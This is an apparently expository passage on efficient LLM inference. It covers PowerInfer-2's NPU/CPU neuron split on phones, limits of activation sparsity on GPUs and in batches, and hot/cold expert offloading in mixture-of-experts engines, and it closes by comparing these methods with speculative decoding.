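Phones have less memory and slower flash than laptops. In *PowerInfer-2*, Xue, Song and colleagues (2024) extended the original PowerInfer to a phone. When they moved half of Mistral-7B's feed-forward weights to flash, the extended PowerInfer slowed from 12.4 to 1.4 tokens a second and spent 82% of its time on reads.

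PowerInfer-2 runs models on phones by dividing the neurons between the neural processing unit (NPU) and the CPU. The NPU is fast at dense multiplication but slower than the CPU at skipping individual neurons, so it gets the hot neurons and computes all of them, whether or not they are active. The CPU computes the cold neurons and uses a predictor to skip inactive ones. For a single sequence, each processor gets half the neurons in a typical layer.

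The engine also overlaps much of its reading with computation. While some of a matrix's weights are still being read, the CPU moves on to neurons from the next matrix that are already in memory. For models stored in 4 bits, the engine first reads the gate weights of a neuron it predicts will be active, then reads the rest only if the gate's output is not zero. With Bamboo-7B, reads took 14% of the time, compared with 77% for Xue and colleagues' own implementation of the method from *LLM in a flash*.

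| Model on a OnePlus 12 phone | Location of feed-forward weights | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo-7B (ReLU-type) | All in memory | llama.cpp | 2.2× |
| Average over several models | Half in flash | llama.cpp | 24.6× |
| Bamboo-7B (ReLU-type) | Half in flash | *LLM in a flash* method | 4.6× |
| Mistral-7B (SiLU) | Half in flash | *LLM in a flash* method | 2.4× |

Much of the 24.6× speedup reflects how slowly llama.cpp runs when weights are in flash, since it relies on the operating system to load them as needed. The last two rows better measure the new engine, and they show the usual disadvantage of SiLU.

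The largest model in the tests was Turbo Sparse's 47-billion-parameter Mixtral, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. It generated 11.7 tokens a second with 19 GB of memory available and 2.1 with 7 GB. In another test, the slowest 1% of tokens took at least 41% longer than average because they needed more neurons that were not in memory.

### Models that fit on the GPU, and large batches

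The gain is smaller when the GPU holds the whole model. GPU memory is fast, so fixed delays, such as starting each GPU program, take a larger share of the time. Scattered reads also use the hardware less efficiently. Deja Vu roughly doubled OPT-175B's speed here, and model casting made the feed-forward layers 1.7 times as fast at 16 bits.

Batching reduces the gain further, because union sparsity replaces s in the formula for r. With the overlap that Lomeli and colleagues measured for unrelated prompts, skipping inactive neurons in a layer with an ordinary gate would cut reading by a factor of 1.6 for eight tokens and 1.2 for 32. Processing prompt tokens together has the same effect. With 128 tokens, nearly every neuron in Turbo Sparse's Mixtral was active for at least one of them, so PowerInfer-2 skips no neurons during prompt processing.

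Even with Sakana and NVIDIA's software, which skips neurons separately for each token, 99.5% sparsity made inference only about 20% faster when processing thousands of tokens.

### Sparse patterns that the hardware supports

Madhyastha and colleagues' sparse training method arranges the zeros in patterns that NVIDIA GPUs can use. The milder pattern, with two zeros in every four values, should double the speed of a multiplication, but they measured a speedup of at most about 1.5 times.

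That pattern exploits only 50% sparsity, far less than squared ReLU produces. One version of the stricter pattern, Venom, divides the activations into blocks of several tokens by 16 neurons. Each block keeps four neurons, the same ones for all its tokens, and each token then keeps two of its four remaining values. This leaves 2 of every 16 values, or 87.5% sparsity, and multiplications ran about six times as fast.

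Different tokens activate different neurons, so real activations don't fall into such blocks. Madhyastha and colleagues group similar neurons early in training, choose groups for each token, and reorder the tokens to put those with the same groups together. Training a feed-forward layer requires six large multiplications, two to compute its output and four to compute gradients, and the method makes all six sparse.

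They estimate that a sparse training step is 2.2 times as fast as a dense one. If half the steps are sparse, training overall is 1.37 times as fast, close to the 1.35 they list for the 1-billion-parameter model. The same calculation gives only about 1.13 for the 7-billion-parameter model, another sign that the 1.39 they list for it is too high. The paper's abstract gives even higher figures, 1.4 to 1.7 times.

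### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models also choose groups of neurons for each token, with the groups built into the architecture. According to *Activation-Aware Balancing of Fused CPU and GPU Expert Execution* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 uses eight of its 256 routed experts in each layer (3.1%), and Kimi-K2 uses eight of 384 (2.1%). The designers fix these shares in advance, and the experts can use SwiGLU.

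The threefold limit does not apply to selecting experts, because the router computes one score per expert, whereas a gate computes one value per neuron. An expert with 2,000 neurons has 6,000 rows and columns of weights, and the router needs only one row to score it. The router also can't miss an important expert the way a predictor can miss an important neuron, because the model is defined to use only the experts the router selects.

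Skipping whole experts also keeps more of its advantage in large batches than skipping individual neurons does. If 64 unrelated tokens are each routed independently to eight of 256 experts, together they use about 87% of the experts, so the machine must still read most of the expert weights from memory. But it can group the tokens routed to the same expert and process them with an ordinary dense multiplication, so each token still needs only 3.1% of the expert arithmetic. Skipping individual neurons could in theory save a similar amount, but it needs special software or sparsity patterns that the hardware supports.

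*Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixture-of-experts design as widely adopted by recent open-weight models. The main reason is probably that each token passes through only a few experts during training as well as inference, so a developer can add many more parameters without a matching rise in training compute. Zeros in a ReLU layer save no compute in ordinary training software. Companies that serve many users at once also gain more from experts than from skipping inactive neurons.

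However, memory still has to hold every expert, as *CCAMoE* (2026) points out. The weights of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash take up 475 GiB, according to Zheng and colleagues, and experts make up over 90% of the parameters in many recent open models. Owners of smaller machines therefore face the problem PowerInfer addressed, but with experts instead of neurons.

### Hot and cold experts

Fiddler, one of the earlier engines for running mixture-of-experts models on a CPU and GPU together, works much like PowerInfer. It measures how often each expert is active on sample text and keeps the most active ones on the GPU, according to *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026). The CPU computes the others. Experts are easier to move than neurons because each is a large block that can cross the PCIe link at close to full speed.

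Current engines differ in how they treat an active expert that isn't on the GPU. KTransformers and Ollama use a fixed split, which leaves the GPU waiting for the CPU while the link between them is mostly idle. FreeToken divides the missing experts, sending some to the GPU and computing the rest on the CPU. AdaOffload, the engine that Zheng and colleagues built, extends this to several GPUs. It estimates the time for a layer's experts as

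max(CPU time, GPU time + transfer time)

and chooses how many experts to transfer so as to minimise it. The engine measures these times with everything running at once, because transfers and CPU computation compete for the same memory bandwidth. It generated text 1.9 to 15.5 times as fast, on average, as the strongest existing engine they tested, depending on the model and hardware.

Offloading can be worthwhile even when every expert fits in GPU memory, because it frees space for stored attention data. In a test with eight L4 data-centre GPUs, keeping all of one model's experts in GPU memory left 5.5 GiB for this data, enough for 124,000 tokens. Offloading some of the experts raised this to 49 GiB, enough for 1.1 million tokens.

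Some experts can also be used far more than others. Pan, He and colleagues (2026), in *TriMoE*, found that in large batches more than 70% of experts were cold and together handled only 8% of the tokens. A middle group of "warm" experts, 20% to 40% of the total, handled up to 70% of the tokens. Their design keeps hot experts on the GPU, gives warm ones to a CPU with fast matrix instructions, and leaves cold ones to small processors inside the memory modules. It predicts each expert's group with a running average like Kairox's momentum score. They report generating text 2.1 to 2.8 times as fast as existing systems, but they simulated the memory-module processors.

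A hot and cold split can therefore work for SwiGLU models if the unit is an expert rather than a neuron. Skipping neurons inside the chosen experts can combine the two kinds of sparsity, although model casting reduced quality more in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is another way to speed up a model, and it can produce several tokens each time the large model's weights are read. It leaves the output unchanged because the large model rejects any drafted tokens that don't fit its own predictions, whereas most ways of making a SwiGLU model sparse change its answers at least slightly. Speculative decoding also works equally well with SwiGLU and doesn't require retraining the large model.

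An engine can combine neuron skipping with speculative decoding, but each reduces the other's benefit. Checking several tokens at once needs more neurons, and the engine must choose which neurons to keep in memory before the large model has accepted or rejected the drafted tokens. The experiments in *LLM in a flash* kept neurons for the tokens up to the point where rejection usually began. With four drafted tokens, OPT-6.7B's time per token on the RTX 4090 machine fell from 84 to 60 milliseconds, a further speedup of 1.4 times, compared with 1.58 times for speculative decoding in its original form.
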